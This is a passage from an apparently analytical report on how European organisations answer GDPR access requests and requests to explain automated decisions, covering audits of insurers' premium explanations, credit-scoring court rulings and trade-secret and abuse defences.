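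Automated tools make replies faster and more likely. In Bufalieri's audit, 17 websites had a button for downloading the data immediately. Among the brokers registered in California, 71.5% of requests through an online form got a response, compared with 42.4% of those by email. Part of this gap probably reflects the companies rather than the forms, since a broker that pays for a request system already takes requests seriously. However, the few download tools in the Leuven audit left out a lot of data. Bufalieri and colleagues sometimes made a second request to the same company under a different GDPR right, the right to take one's data to another service. The second file contained far more, including details of every session.

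Whether an organisation answers also depends on what kind it is. A web shop wants to keep the customers who send it requests, an incentive that a data broker lacks because the people who write to it are not its customers. National habits may also play a part. German app makers gave Herrmann and Lindemann satisfactory answers in 44% of cases at the first enquiry and 74% at the second, the best result of any country. The audits in Leuven in 2017 (74%) and California in 2025 (57%) differ in almost every respect, so the lower figure in California doesn't show a decline.

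The hardest problem is deciding whether a reply is complete. Herrmann and Lindemann used an unusually good method: they recorded what each app transmitted to its maker, and accepted a reply only if it contained those values or correctly said that the app had sent none. Pöhn and colleagues kept a diary of everything they did on each site for a month and compared it with the download. TikTok's file seemed complete by that test, but noyb says TikTok failed to complete its answer despite repeated follow-ups. Both may be right, because a diary can reveal missing activity but not missing details about recipients or storage periods, and the two tests took place at different times.

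A company can get a failing grade without having done anything wrong. Pöhn and colleagues gave one to the messaging app Signal because it offers no way to make an access request. Signal says that it cannot read its users' messages and that their content is stored on the users' phones, so it may have had very little to send.

### The same companies, asked again

If the hopeful reading is right and lawmakers and authorities can fix the problem, replies should have improved since 2018. The fairest test is to ask the same companies twice, some time apart, and three groups of researchers have done this.

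Urban and colleagues repeated their June 2018 requests in September. The share of advertising companies that sent data or said they had none rose from 58% to 64%, a difference of about two companies. But the number that sent data fell from 14 to eight, according to the study's count of file formats, so the improvement apparently came from companies that said they had none. Three months is also a short time, and in June many companies were still getting used to the new law.

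Kröger, Lindemann and Herrmann tested the makers of 225 apps repeatedly between 2015 and 2019, before and after the GDPR took effect. Van Kempen and colleagues report that 77% to 83% of the app makers responded, depending on the round. This narrow range suggests that the GDPR did little to change how often app makers reply. Response rates don't measure the quality of the replies, but *Lessons in VCR Repair* describes weaknesses in app makers' procedures that persisted after the law became enforceable.

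The longest comparison, *Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses* (Pöhn and Gruschka, 2025), examines the content of the data that two long-term users of Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, LinkedIn, Microsoft and WhatsApp received in November 2018 and November 2023. Most services sent more in 2023, partly because they had launched new products. WhatsApp's reply had become easier to read. Microsoft's remained poor because its request process broke down repeatedly and the one file that arrived contained nothing about the account or emails. None of the seven services met every requirement.

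The comparison also revealed omissions that no single request could have shown. Amazon's 2023 reply included 44 new files with old contents, including orders from 2012 and viewing history from 2014. Amazon had held this data in 2018 but had not sent it. Apple's new folders also contained records from as early as 2011. An auditor who saw Amazon's many folders in 2018 could easily have graded the reply as complete, so even careful audits may overstate how many replies are complete. Pöhn and Gruschka declined to call any reply complete.

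This modestly supports the hopeful reading. Some of the largest companies disclose more than they did when the GDPR was new, but the repeated tests don't show that companies in general have become much more likely to answer.

### What organisations say about themselves

Official figures appear more favourable. In 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, coordinated an inquiry in which 30 authorities questioned controllers about access requests. In the EDPB's *2024 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2025), 11 authorities described compliance among the controllers that answered as high, one as very high and seven as average. Ten gave no overall rating, because the controllers varied too much or too few had answered.

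The authorities contacted 13,893 controllers, and 1,185 (about one in twelve) answered. Three authorities that wrote to thousands of controllers account for much of the shortfall. Others contacted far fewer. Ireland's DPC (2025), for example, questioned 30 organisations. Every controller answered where the questionnaire was part of a formal investigation, but elsewhere it was often voluntary. Companies that ignore access requests will probably also skip an optional survey about them, so those with the worst records are likely to be missing from the results.

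The organisations that answered the authorities mainly described their procedures, such as whether they had trained staff, template letters and tracking software. Some authorities asked to see internal documents and others did not. An access audit instead tests whether the procedures work when a request arrives. Some authorities themselves remarked that controllers who knew the official guidance did not necessarily apply it.

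Controllers can also under-report without meaning to, because they can only report the requests they recognised. About 74% of the controllers said they had received ten or fewer access requests in 2023. This surprised many authorities, because a few of these controllers were large and the authorities had received questions or complaints about some of them. The EDPB thinks controllers probably under-reported. Staff may mistake a request for a complaint or a general question, especially if the writer does not mention the GDPR. The company then has no record of failing to answer a request, but an auditor who sent it would record that no answer came.

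When the authorities looked at details, they found much the same faults as the auditors. Some controllers searched only their main databases, and some sent a link to the privacy policy instead of information about the person who had asked. Many named only categories of recipients, although the Court of Justice had ruled in 2023 that people are normally entitled to the actual names. The EDPB's ratings and the audits conflict less than their overall results suggest, because an authority can be satisfied that a company takes requests seriously and still find its replies incomplete.

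Companies that have to publish figures on requests sometimes report poor results. Xandr, an advertising broker owned by Microsoft, reported a response rate of 0% for access and deletion requests in 2022, according to noyb. In California, where brokers must disclose how many requests they receive, *Privacy Without Remedy* (2026) found that 45% of the 522 registered brokers reported none.

The EDPB found that controllers that received more requests generally handled them better, probably because they had built a system for it. An audit gives a small gaming forum the same weight as Amazon, although far more people send requests to Amazon. The average person who asks may therefore be more likely to get a prompt reply than the average company's record suggests. Asking a large company helps less with getting a complete reply. Many of the incomplete and missing replies in noyb's files came from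 big technology companies, and Amazon did not hand over those old orders until some time after 2018.

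## What people receive when they ask how a decision was made

Companies usually reply when a customer asks how their software reached a decision, but they rarely explain the decision. A typical reply lists some of the facts the company considers, such as address and age, but leaves out how much each one counts and what the company has on record for that customer. Few researchers have tested this, and most of them asked about home insurance prices, so the evidence is much thinner than for access requests in general.

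### Who asked, and for what

Sørum and Presthus (2020) wrote to 15 consumer companies, using both the right of access and the right to take one's data to another service. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Dexe, Franke and colleagues, 2022) reports that none of the 15 explained its algorithms or automated decisions. But a company that receives a long list of demands can answer the easy ones and skip the rest, and some of the 15 may not have made automated decisions.

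In *An Empirical Investigation of the Right to Explanation Under GDPR in Insurance*, Dexe, Ledendal and Franke (2020) studied a single question about home insurance. Between December 2018 and March 2019, customers of seven insurers, which together hold 90–95% of the Swedish market, asked how the company had set their premium. Home insurance suited the study because nearly everyone in Sweden has a policy and every policy has a price, so the researchers did not need to find people whom software had refused. The data involved are also not very sensitive, which makes customers more willing to share the replies.

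A larger team repeated the test with 19 more insurers in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands and Poland between December 2020 and May 2021. The 2022 study covers all 26, including the seven Swedish ones. Most of the volunteers were colleagues or acquaintances of the researchers, and Panoptykon, a Polish campaign group, helped find some in Poland. Each insurer heard from only one customer, because several identical letters within a few weeks would have revealed that a study was under way.

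The letter cited Article 15(1)(h) and asked "how the premium of my home insurance is determined". The insurer could answer with formulas or in ordinary prose. The request was polite and clear, but it did not explicitly ask for the customer's own data or result, so an insurer could reasonably read it as a request for a general explanation. It also said that the article should apply if pricing was automated and based on personal data, which allowed insurers to reply that theirs was not.

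In spring 2021, researchers in Germany watched 12 household insurance customers use the same right. The customers were between their twenties and their seventies. None was an expert in data protection, computing or insurance, and none had used the right before. Between them, they had policies with 11 companies, including nine of the country's ten largest insurers. Each customer sat at home with their own computer or phone and thought aloud while looking for the address to send the request to. The researchers then supplied a standard letter and asked the customer not to read the reply until they could open it together.

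In a much broader study, *Please understand we cannot provide further information*, Wulf and Seizov (2022) graded replies from 100 organisations operating in Germany, including airlines, banks, online shops, insurers and public authorities. They or their colleagues already had accounts or contracts with these organisations. They asked about any use of AI, algorithms or automated decisions, which goes well beyond what Article 15(1)(h) clearly requires. For a master's thesis, Firingou, a lawyer who studied at KU Leuven, asked Facebook, YouTube, LinkedIn, Spotify and Netflix how they choose recommended content and adverts. She described the results on the website of Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital rights group.

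### Replies that miss the question

Insurers reply to requests more reliably than most organisations in the general audits. Of the 26 that Dexe and colleagues counted, 24 replied. One Finnish and one Polish insurer did not, and the Polish insurer had still sent nothing three months after the legal deadline. The count excludes two more Polish companies, one because its contact form did not work for the request and the other because of a problem identifying the policyholder. Counting both as failures would lower the response rate from 92% to 86%.

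The fastest reply took two hours and the slowest took two and a half months, both in Sweden. Danish insurers took 6 to 22 days, the three Finnish insurers that replied took 4 to 23, and the Dutch ones took 4 to 44. Two Polish insurers missed the one-month deadline, by one week and two weeks. Whether a reply was late is partly a matter of judgement. The 2020 paper found that at least three of the seven Swedish replies probably broke the rule against undue delay, but the 2022 study faults only one of them.

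In Germany, ten of the eleven insurers replied, nine within a month and one after more than four months. The eleventh insurer's customer waited two months and then phoned. Staff told him that nobody read the mailbox he had written to, although it was the company's data protection address. He sent the letter again to the main address but had received no answer by the end of the study.

Some of the German replies had little to do with the question. One insurer sent its customer a form asking her to consent to the use of her data for advertising. Another would have done fairly well in an ordinary access audit, because it sent all the personal data it held on the customer, including the name of the adviser who had sold her the policy. But it did not say whether software had made any decision about her.

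Wulf and Seizov found the same confusion across many industries. Of the 100 organisations in their study, 64 gave the information after one message, 21 needed two or three messages, and 15 needed four to eight. Exchanges were often long because the organisation ignored the part about AI and sent its privacy policy or its standard reply to access requests. In the end, 46 organisations wrote a reply to the question, 22 sent a standard GDPR text that mentioned AI, and 32 copied or pointed to their privacy policy.

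A privacy policy is a poor substitute for a direct answer. Booking.com said that it matched callers' phone numbers to reservations and scanned messages, and promised "suitable measures" if it used automated means that significantly affect people, but the customer could not tell whether it used them. The gaming platform Steam answered that it processes data only when someone uses a feature that requires it, and linked to a policy that did not explicitly mention automated decisions. When the researchers asked again, support staff referred them back to the policy.

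Wulf and Seizov inferred that most companies have a routine for access requests but none for questions about AI. The German insurance replies fit this. If the inference is right, the explanations are poor because staff see a mention of the GDPR and send their standard reply, rather than because companies ignore privacy requests.

Firingou also encountered avoidance and ignorance of the right among the five online services. She judged the explanations she did get generic, fragmentary and misleading. Some services refused to explain fully, citing trade secrets or arguing that recommendations do not affect people significantly enough to trigger the duty to explain. Her short account does not break down the results by company.

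### Factors without weights

Most insurers addressed the question. Dexe and colleagues recorded whether each reply mentioned any of 11 factors, including address, living area, the customer's age, the number of people in the household, past claims and security measures such as locks. Two insurers did not reply, and three replied without naming any factor. The other 21 named between two and ten, with a median of five. Address was mentioned most often.

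Only four of the 26 insurers, two Danish and two Swedish, described how any factor affected the price. One Danish insurer wrote that it charges less in neighbourhoods with a low risk of burglary. One Swedish insurer explained that it charges customers more if they are young and belong to a group with more damage claims, and less if they have been with the company for a long time without claiming.

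Even fewer insurers disclosed actual amounts. Two Danish insurers told customers the exact price reductions in their premium. None of the insurers disclosed a full set of weights or a formula, and Dexe and colleagues concluded that no reply seemed to cover everything that must go into the price. For example, the maximum payout after a fire or theft surely affects the price, but hardly any insurer outside Denmark mentioned it.

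No insurer told the customer what would have changed the price, for example how much a better lock would lower it. Dexe and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people found such explanations especially useful because they could act on them.

It is hard to predict which insurers will explain more. Danish insurers were slightly more forthcoming than the others, but with five companies this could be chance. Large companies did no better than small ones, and the one start-up did no better or worse than its older competitors. Customer-owned insurers, which have less reason to keep secrets from their customers, were no more open. Companies that invoked business secrecy were not consistently less open either, since some withheld only the formula and described the rest quite fully.

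One German insurer showed that companies can explain more. It listed in bullet points all the information behind a customer's premium for an ordinary household policy, with figures and percentages for the weight of individual factors. The customer could see what she might change to pay less, and could in principle have compared the list with a competitor's. Ten other companies sold much the same product, but none gave a similar explanation.

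The replies about credit checks, which are closer to the disputes in Germany and Austria, were worse. Of the 100 organisations that Wulf and Seizov graded, 22 disclosed that they check customers' creditworthiness automatically. Twelve of these gave no details of the method, and only three of the twelve named the kinds of data they used. Another nine referred to a "mathematical-statistical procedure" or something similar, which could mean anything from a simple average to a neural network, and three of those nine named the kinds of data.

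Only Mister Spex, an online optician, named both its method and its data. It uses logistic regression, a standard technique that adds up weighted facts about a person and converts the total into a probability. The company uses a customer's address and past payment behaviour to estimate the probability of a payment problem. It also compares customers with others like them. A customer who reads this knows what kind of calculation the company runs and which records to check, but not how much weight their address carries relative to their payment history.

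Wulf and Seizov judged that 18 of the 100 replies fully addressed the organisation's use of AI, 45 did so only in part, and six were opaque. The other 31 stated that the organisation did not make automated decisions. On a more lenient test, 57 replies were clear and gave the information the GDPR requires. That figure is probably higher than 18 partly because it includes some of those 31 replies, since a company can clearly deny using AI in a single sentence.

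### One letter, line by line

Dexe and colleagues print one reply in full as a representative example. It comes from a Swedish insurer they call SE7, and it is friendly, short and easy to read. The table breaks the reply into separate statements. For each one, it shows whether the insurer named a factor, indicated whether the factor raises or lowers the price, gave a weight, and stated what it had on record for this customer. It also shows whether the customer could spot and contest an error from the letter alone. The last two rows come from other insurers' replies, for comparison.

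| What the insurer wrote | Factor named | Direction given | Weight given | Tied to this customer | Contestable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| We consider where you live | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| ... how many people are in your household | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| ... how old you are | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| ... how long you have been insured with us | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| ... how many claims you have | Yes | No | No | No | No |
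| ... how many claims come from a residential area | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| We aim for premiums that are fair in relation to risk | No | No | No | No | No |
| Insurance spreads the cost of damage over all customers | No | No | No | No | No |
| We do not disclose our formulas | No | No | No | No | No |
| *A Danish insurer:* you pay less where burglary is rare | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| *Another Danish insurer:* number of people: 2 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |

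SE7 named six factors and gave nothing else the customer could use. A third of the statements in the table are about insurance in general or the company's right to keep its formulas secret.

Customers can guess that more claims mean a higher price, and perhaps how burglary affects it, but they can't reliably guess the effect of the other factors on the list. Being young raised the price at another Swedish insurer, though someone might expect older people to pay more because they own more. Long-standing customers might get a discount for loyalty or pay extra because they are unlikely to leave. Even a customer who guesses every direction correctly can't tell whether their age changed the premium by one per cent or by thirty.

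The plainest line in the table, "Number of people: 2", is also the most useful, because a customer who lives alone can see at once that something is wrong. The insurer already has this value in its database, and printing it reveals nothing about its formula or any other secret. SE7's customer could presumably get the same values by sending a second, ordinary request for a copy of their data and comparing the two letters. SE7 could have made that unnecessary by adding six entries to its own letter.

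### Different accounts of the same system

Two of the 12 German customers had policies with the same insurer and sent it the same letter at the same address. One received a list of factors, while the other received something close to a formula. According to the second reply, the insurer sets a rate for each insured risk, which depends on whether the customer lives in a city or the country, and multiplies the rate by the living space. It then subtracts discounts and adds insurance tax.

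Suppose, to use invented figures, that the rates for fire, theft and water damage in the second customer's zone add up to €1.50 per square metre. Insuring an 80-square-metre flat then costs €120 a year before discounts and tax. If the insurer has wrongly recorded 90 square metres, the customer is charged €135. Anyone who knows the formula understands that floor area matters this much and has a reason to check it, whereas the first customer, who received only a list, might not bother. But the insurer told the second customer neither the rates nor the floor area on record, so that customer would still have had to write again to find the mistake.

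Four different employees signed the two replies, and the answer apparently depended on who opened the letter. This complicates the results from the 26 insurers, each of which heard from a single customer. A poor reply may reflect company policy or just how one employee handled the request. The lack of any pattern by size or ownership is about what one would expect if the employee matters a good deal.

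Companies in the same business also gave very different accounts of systems that are probably similar. Wulf and Seizov compared eight airlines and one frequent-flyer programme. British Airways and Delta reported no automated processing. Finnair said it sorts customers into segments by their travel history, Ryanair described software that assigns seats to keep the plane balanced, and Lufthansa mentioned checks for creditworthiness and stolen cards. It seems unlikely that only Ryanair balances its planes by computer or that only Lufthansa checks for stolen cards. Wulf and Seizov thought it would take all nine replies combined to get near the truth.

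The researchers could check one item independently, the use of cookies. All 100 organisations used them on their websites, but only about a third mentioned them in their replies. Many people would not call cookies AI or an automated decision, so a company could leave them out in good faith. Other omissions are harder to excuse. One online shop claimed that outside companies' cookies were its only automated processing, although its own privacy policy also mentioned automatic filtering of messages for spam and fraud.

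Wulf and Seizov attribute most of this to the lack of a common standard rather than to deliberate concealment. Either way, someone who gets a short reply cannot tell whether the company's system is simple or the employee who replied wrote little about it.

### What authorities and the public report

Custers and Heijne asked data protection authorities whether controllers describe the workings or rationale of their algorithms in practice. Only ten of the 21 respondents answered this question, and seven of the ten (70%) said no. On the question of what controllers ought to provide, 69% of those who answered considered such a description essential.

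Information about consequences, such as whether a low credit score will make a phone contract more expensive or unavailable, was just as scarce. Only one of the eight authorities reported that controllers list the advantages and disadvantages for the person, and only two reported that controllers quantify the significance. Four thought that controllers adapt the information to the individual, which is more favourable than any result from the tests with real letters.

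These are impressions based on few cases. Only the Maltese and Spanish authorities could name a complaint about access to information on automated decisions. Each named one, and the Maltese complaint predated the GDPR. An authority that has seen at most one such dispute has little basis for describing what companies usually do. The survey agrees with the tests on the main point, but it is weaker evidence than a figure from 21 countries might suggest.

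Ordinary people seem more satisfied than auditors with the replies they get. Wulf and Seizov surveyed 835 British people, most of them frequent online shoppers. About one in ten had used the GDPR to ask a company about their data; about 7% of the sample were satisfied with the reply and 3% were not. Most of those who asked probably wanted their data, not an explanation of an algorithm. They also had no list of legal requirements to check the reply against, so they could have been satisfied with one that an auditor would fail.

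The same survey gives some support to both sides of the argument over whether people want explanations. Edwards and Veale suspected that most do not, and 77% of respondents had never felt the need to make a request. But when asked how much they would like to know about algorithms that make decisions about them, 79% wanted at least the basic logic, and 59% also wanted to know which of their personal data went into it. Saying so in a survey takes far less effort than writing to a company and reading its reply. Still, most respondents wanted both the logic and the personal data, which is roughly what the letter from SE7 lacked.

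### What the small samples allow

None of the 26 insurers gave an exhaustive explanation, but this result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11% among all insurers. If a share *p* of all insurers gave exhaustive explanations, a random sample of 26 would contain none of them with probability (1 − *p*)²⁶. This probability is 26% for *p* = 5%, and it falls to about 5%, the usual threshold for ruling something out, for *p* = 11%.

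The range for partial successes is wider. Two of the 26 insurers (8%) disclosed actual amounts, and Wilson's method gives an interval of 2% to 24%. It is fair to conclude that most insurers in these countries did not disclose amounts, but the interval is too wide to conclude that only one in thirteen does.

These calculations treat the insurers as random draws from a large pool, which they were not. In Sweden the seven companies made up almost the entire market, so the companies left out add little uncertainty. In Poland and the Netherlands the insurers tested held less than half of the market. The larger uncertainty probably comes from variation within each company, as the two German customers of one insurer discovered, and an interval based on one letter per company cannot capture it. The coding adds more uncertainty because nobody compared all 26 letters directly. No member of the team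 could read all five languages, and each researcher kept the replies of the volunteers they had recruited.

Wulf and Seizov collected 100 replies, but their count leaves out organisations that did not answer. Facebook is evidently not among the 100, since the researchers mention at the end of their paper that it never replied. They do not report how many others failed to reply. The 18% that fully addressed their use of AI is therefore a share of those that replied, and the share of all organisations contacted must be lower if many ignored the letter.

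Price is also an odd thing to ask about when studying how companies explain refusals, because home insurance customers have already got the cover they wanted and are only curious about the cost. Several insurers denied that setting a price is an automated decision in the legal sense, and the researchers were unsure whether the duty to explain applied. Even the 22 replies on credit checks went to people who were already customers or users of the organisations they asked. None of these tests followed a group of people whom software had turned down, although such people have the most to gain from an explanation and the clearest right to one.

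The systems behind the insurance prices were probably simple. Dexe and colleagues cite interviews suggesting that insurers were not yet using AI extensively, and the German insurer's formula can be worked out on a pocket calculator. The companies therefore cannot blame their poor replies on a model that nobody understands. An insurer that multiplies a rate by a floor area could explain this in two sentences, but most insurers either chose not to explain their prices or did not think of it.

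There is little more than anecdotal evidence on how companies explain complicated models. FreeNow, a taxi app, told Wulf and Seizov that it uses a random forest, which combines the results of many small decision trees, to determine whether a customer may pay through the app. They found the explanation well formulated. So a company can at least describe such a model in general terms, though explaining why it turned down a particular customer is much harder.

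The companies in all these tests also responded before the Court of Justice's 2025 ruling in the Austrian case, when the law was still unsettled.

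## Are the missing explanations evasion or a correct reading of the law?

Some of the missing explanations are evasion, some reflect a correct reading of the law, and many probably result from confusion. Companies that denied making an automated decision often had a defensible reading of the law, at least until December 2023. Companies that cited trade secrets to avoid explaining anything mostly had no such defence. Those that answered a different question had no legal ground for doing so, though their staff may have misunderstood the request. A few organisations have called access requests abusive, an argument the Court of Justice did not rule on until March 2026.

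The rulings on these points all came after the audits of explanation requests. They still apply to the earlier refusals, because the Court of Justice's interpretation of a provision normally holds from the date the provision first applied. A company that refused a request in 2019 because it misread the law therefore acted unlawfully, but it was not necessarily being evasive, since it could have held that reading in good faith and with support from good scholars.

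### "We made no automated decision"

Of the 100 organisations that Wulf and Seizov graded, 31 said they made no automated decisions. Insurers gave Dexe and colleagues more elaborate versions of this answer. A Polish insurer wrote that its software had an "auxiliary, not a decisive, function". A Finnish insurer said that software calculated the price but an insurance officer took part and made the final decision. Another Finnish insurer argued that a price is only an offer to the customer, not a decision.

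A few words in Article 15(1)(h) determine whether such a reply excuses a company from giving an explanation. The controller must disclose the automated decision-making "referred to in Article 22(1) and (4)" and, "at least in those cases", give meaningful information about the logic. On the narrow reading, "those cases" are the solely automated decisions that Article 22 regulates, so the duty to explain covers only them and anything more is good practice. On the broad reading, Article 22 decisions are only the main example, and people can ask about the logic of automated decisions in general.

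If an officer approves a price that software has calculated, the insurer owes no explanation under the narrow reading, provided the officer has a real role in the decision. It probably does owe one under the broad reading. Recital 63 supports the broad reading because it refers to the logic involved in "any automatic personal data processing", but it is not binding.

The GDPR's language versions also point in different directions. Dexe and colleagues compared six of them:

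| Language | Relevant wording | Reading it favours |
|---|---|---|
| English | "at least in those cases" follows the reference to Article 22 | Narrow |
| Dutch | Close to the English | Narrow |
| Danish | "as a minimum" replaces "at least in those cases" | Narrow, with more room for the broad reading |
| Swedish | No comma after the word for "profiling" | Broad |
| Polish | "Referred to" belongs to "profiling", and the duty to inform belongs to "decision-making" | Broad |
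| Finnish | "Among other things" comes before the reference to Article 22 | Broad |

All language versions of the law have equal force. The Swedish team wrote its letter on the broad reading and noticed the narrow one only when colleagues from other countries joined. An insurer's customer service department could overlook the difference too, since specialists did. But the wording does not seem to explain which insurers denied making automated decisions. Two of the three Finnish insurers that replied said they made no automated decision on price, although the Finnish text is one of the broad ones.

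The Court of Justice has not chosen between the readings. Its 2025 ruling in the Austrian phone case covers only decisions within Article 22(1). The judges compared language versions of a different word, "meaningful", which is closer to "useful" in Dutch and "relevant" in Romanian, and treated the meanings as complementary. A lawyer could argue for treating the versions of "at least in those cases" the same way, which would help the broad reading. Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote in a circular to the credit-scoring trade that the duty exists "at any rate" for Article 22 decisions, and left open whether it applies to others.

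### When a score is already a decision

Credit agencies make their own version of this denial by saying that they only supply a number and somebody else decides. A German lender refused a loan to a woman whom the court papers call OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a private German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to erase some entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method in broad terms, but would not disclose which facts it used or how much each counted. It called these details trade secrets and said that its clients made the actual decisions.

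OQ complained to the data protection authority of the German state of Hesse in 2018, and in 2020 the authority declined to order SCHUFA to do more. So for several years, a company that refused in this way could cite a regulator's decision in its support.

OQ went to court in Wiesbaden, and the court there referred the case to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice considered the three conditions of Article 22: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically. On the third condition, the Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan if the score is too low. The judges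 concluded that the score itself is the decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it.

They also had a practical reason. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could ask the bank for an explanation, but the bank generally does not know how SCHUFA calculated the score, and SCHUFA would have no duty to tell her. Two companies could then split a decision between them so that neither had to explain it.

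The legal site Verfassungsblog (2023) noted that the ruling depends heavily on what the Wiesbaden court had found about banks. An agency whose clients actually weigh a score against other evidence could still win.

KSV1870, an Austrian credit agency, tried a similar defence and lost. In October 2023 a man applied for electricity and gas from a supplier called Unsere Wasserkraft. The company welcomed him as a customer by email, then rejected him within a minute because of his credit rating. noyb's *Unsere Wasserkraft & KSV 1870* reports that the supplier sent him to the agency for an explanation, while the agency said its business partners had to check individual cases. KSV1870 told the authority that its score was a "simple recommendation". The supplier argued that it owed him no explanation because he had found energy elsewhere and the rejection therefore had no significant effect.

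In September 2025, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025) found that both companies had breached the duty to explain, although KSV1870 had also pointed out that it calculated the score before the SCHUFA ruling. The man had ended up with a competitor on worse terms. noyb (2025) expected the companies to appeal.

The authority did accept that the supplier's automated rejection was lawful because the supplier needed the process to conclude contracts, as the German privacy blog datenschutz notizen reported in *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*. But the supplier still had to explain the rejection. A company may therefore have to explain an automated decision even when the automation is legal.

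### "That is a trade secret"

Trade secrecy was the main issue in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the case about the phone contract for 10 euros a month. After the operator turned down the customer, CK, she complained to the Austrian authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain its credit assessment. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected everything beyond the little it had already told her.

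In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the logic or at least give proper reasons why it could not. The ruling became final, but the company sent CK nothing more. She asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, and the city decided that the company had done enough. She challenged that decision in Vienna's administrative court, which asked the Court of Justice what the company had to tell her. The Court of Justice answered on 27 February 2025, more than five years after the original ruling.

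The Court of Justice of the EU held that a bare formula is not an explanation, and that a complicated system does not excuse a company from explaining it. The judges also considered CK's good score, which did not fit the refusal. Dun & Bradstreet might have shown her one profile and given the phone operator another. If so, she can demand the second profile as part of her own data. She can also demand an explanation of why the two differ, because that is part of the logic of the decision.

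Austrian law had supported the company's position on secrecy. The country's data protection act excluded access, as a rule, wherever it would reveal a trade secret. The judges held that EU law does not allow such a general exclusion, because the authority or court that receives the disputed material must weigh the interests in each case. The authority's staff have a duty of professional secrecy, so handing the material over does not make it public. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a post on a consumer-law blog, points out that consumers still cannot demand the weights directly from the agency.

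Under EU law, information is a trade secret only if people in the trade do not generally know it, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Many insurers' formulas and exact tariffs could qualify, but an insurer's use of the customer's address could not, since most of its competitors say they use it too. It is also hard to see how the floor area an insurer has on record for a customer could be secret from that customer.

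Most of the insurers that cited secrecy in the audits still named some factors, and they may have been entitled to withhold the rest. A company that cited secrecy to withhold everything went against Recital 63, which has been part of the GDPR from the start. Austrian companies, however, could at least cite their national law until 2025. Some replies seem confused rather than strategic. One Danish insurer called its calculation a trade secret and cited Article 22 of the GDPR, which has no exception for trade secrets. It may have meant a provision of Danish law.

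A company can also give more than a list of factors without disclosing the full formula. A lender, for example, can tell an applicant what would have changed the result. A competitor with enough of these answers could reconstruct a simple points table, so the companies' worry has some basis. But since 2025, a company with that worry has had to take it to the authority or a court.

KSV1870 told the Austrian authority in March 2025 that its case was different and that it had already explained the logic precisely enough. The authority ordered the agency to disclose which of the man's data it used, on what mathematical and statistical principles, how much each item mattered and how it affected the result. The order does not mention handing over the formula. The trade publication PPC Land reports in *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* that an Austrian court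 has also rejected a credit agency's claim of secrecy under the new test.

### Replies to some other question

The German insurer that answered an explanation request with an advertising consent form neither refused the request nor gave a reason that anyone could check against the law. That is a fault in itself, because Article 12 requires a controller that does not act on a request to tell the person why within a month and to mention the right to complain.

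There is a good case that staff simply sent their standard reply to access requests, with no intention of evading them. In Wulf and Seizov's study, 36 of the 100 organisations gave the information only after the researchers wrote again. A company with a policy of evasion would have less reason to give the information after a second polite email, although some of the 36 may have hoped that the customer would lose interest.

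But a company can benefit from confusion without planning it. A customer who is sent ten pages of privacy policy may think the answer is in there somewhere, when an open refusal would have given them something to contest. Repeated failures are harder to excuse. The energy supplier in the KSV1870 case received the man's request in December 2023. In April 2025, with a complaint pending and lawyers involved, it confirmed that it had rejected him because of the agency's score. It again referred him to what the agency had told him rather than explaining the logic itself.

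### "This request is abusive"

Article 12(5) lets a controller refuse requests that are manifestly unfounded or excessive. Brillen Rottler, an optician in Arnsberg, Germany, used it to refuse a man who had signed up for its newsletter and asked for his data thirteen days later. According to press reports, blog posts and lawyers' newsletters, he systematically subscribed to companies' newsletters, requested his data and then claimed compensation. He denied any abuse and demanded at least 1,000 euros from the optician for refusing his request.

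The Court of Justice ruled in *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (2026) that even a first request can be excessive, but the company has to prove it. It must show that the person made the request with an abusive intention, such as artificially creating the conditions for a claim, and not to learn how their data was processed and check that the processing was lawful. Courts should consider whether the person gave their data freely, why they gave it, how soon the request followed, and how they behaved. The consumer-law commentary *C-526/24 Brillen Rottler* (2026) explains that public reports of similar requests to other companies can count as evidence but are not enough alone. In *When access requests become abusive*, datenschutz notizen expects that companies will rarely meet this standard.

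The ruling also makes it riskier to wrongly refuse an access request. A person can claim compensation for a breach of the right of access itself if they can show real damage that their own conduct did not cause.

Audits partly resemble the conduct the optician complained about. The Leuven students opened accounts partly to send requests, and they sent the same template to many companies. But they wanted to know what the services did with their data, and they were not after money. That is close to the purpose the judges protect, though the judges had in mind people defending their own rights, and researchers have wider interests. The insurance studies are less open to the optician's complaint, since real customers asked about prices they were paying. The sharing-economy platform that deleted a Leuven student's account said only that real users never ask such things, which would fall far short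 of the proof a company needs today. The EU's pending reform could still change the rule.

### Why a false denial looks like a true one

Some denials in the audits are probably true. The Finnish insurer that called its price an offer also said it uses automated decisions to accept customers and settle claims. A company trying to hide its automation would be unlikely to volunteer this. One Danish insurer denied making automated decisions on price but gave one of the fullest explanations in the study.

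If the narrow reading is right and a home insurance premium does not affect people significantly, the 21 insurers that named factors did more than the law required. Dexe and colleagues raised this possibility. Apart from late and missing replies, they found no response that they could confidently call a breach of the GDPR. But they also noted that an insurer that lists its variables and describes how each affects the price seems to be describing an algorithm, whatever it calls the result.

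An auditor cannot tell from the letters whether a missing explanation is evasion or a correct reading of the law. Suppose that 100 insurers receive the same request, and that in 40 of them an employee reviews each price and sometimes changes it. All 40 truthfully deny making solely automated decisions. Of the other 60, 20 send the same denial although nobody reviews the prices. The auditor has 60 denials, a third of them false, and cannot identify the false ones from their wording. Some of the 20 false denials may be honest mistakes, because the person who answers the mail may believe that a colleague checks the prices.

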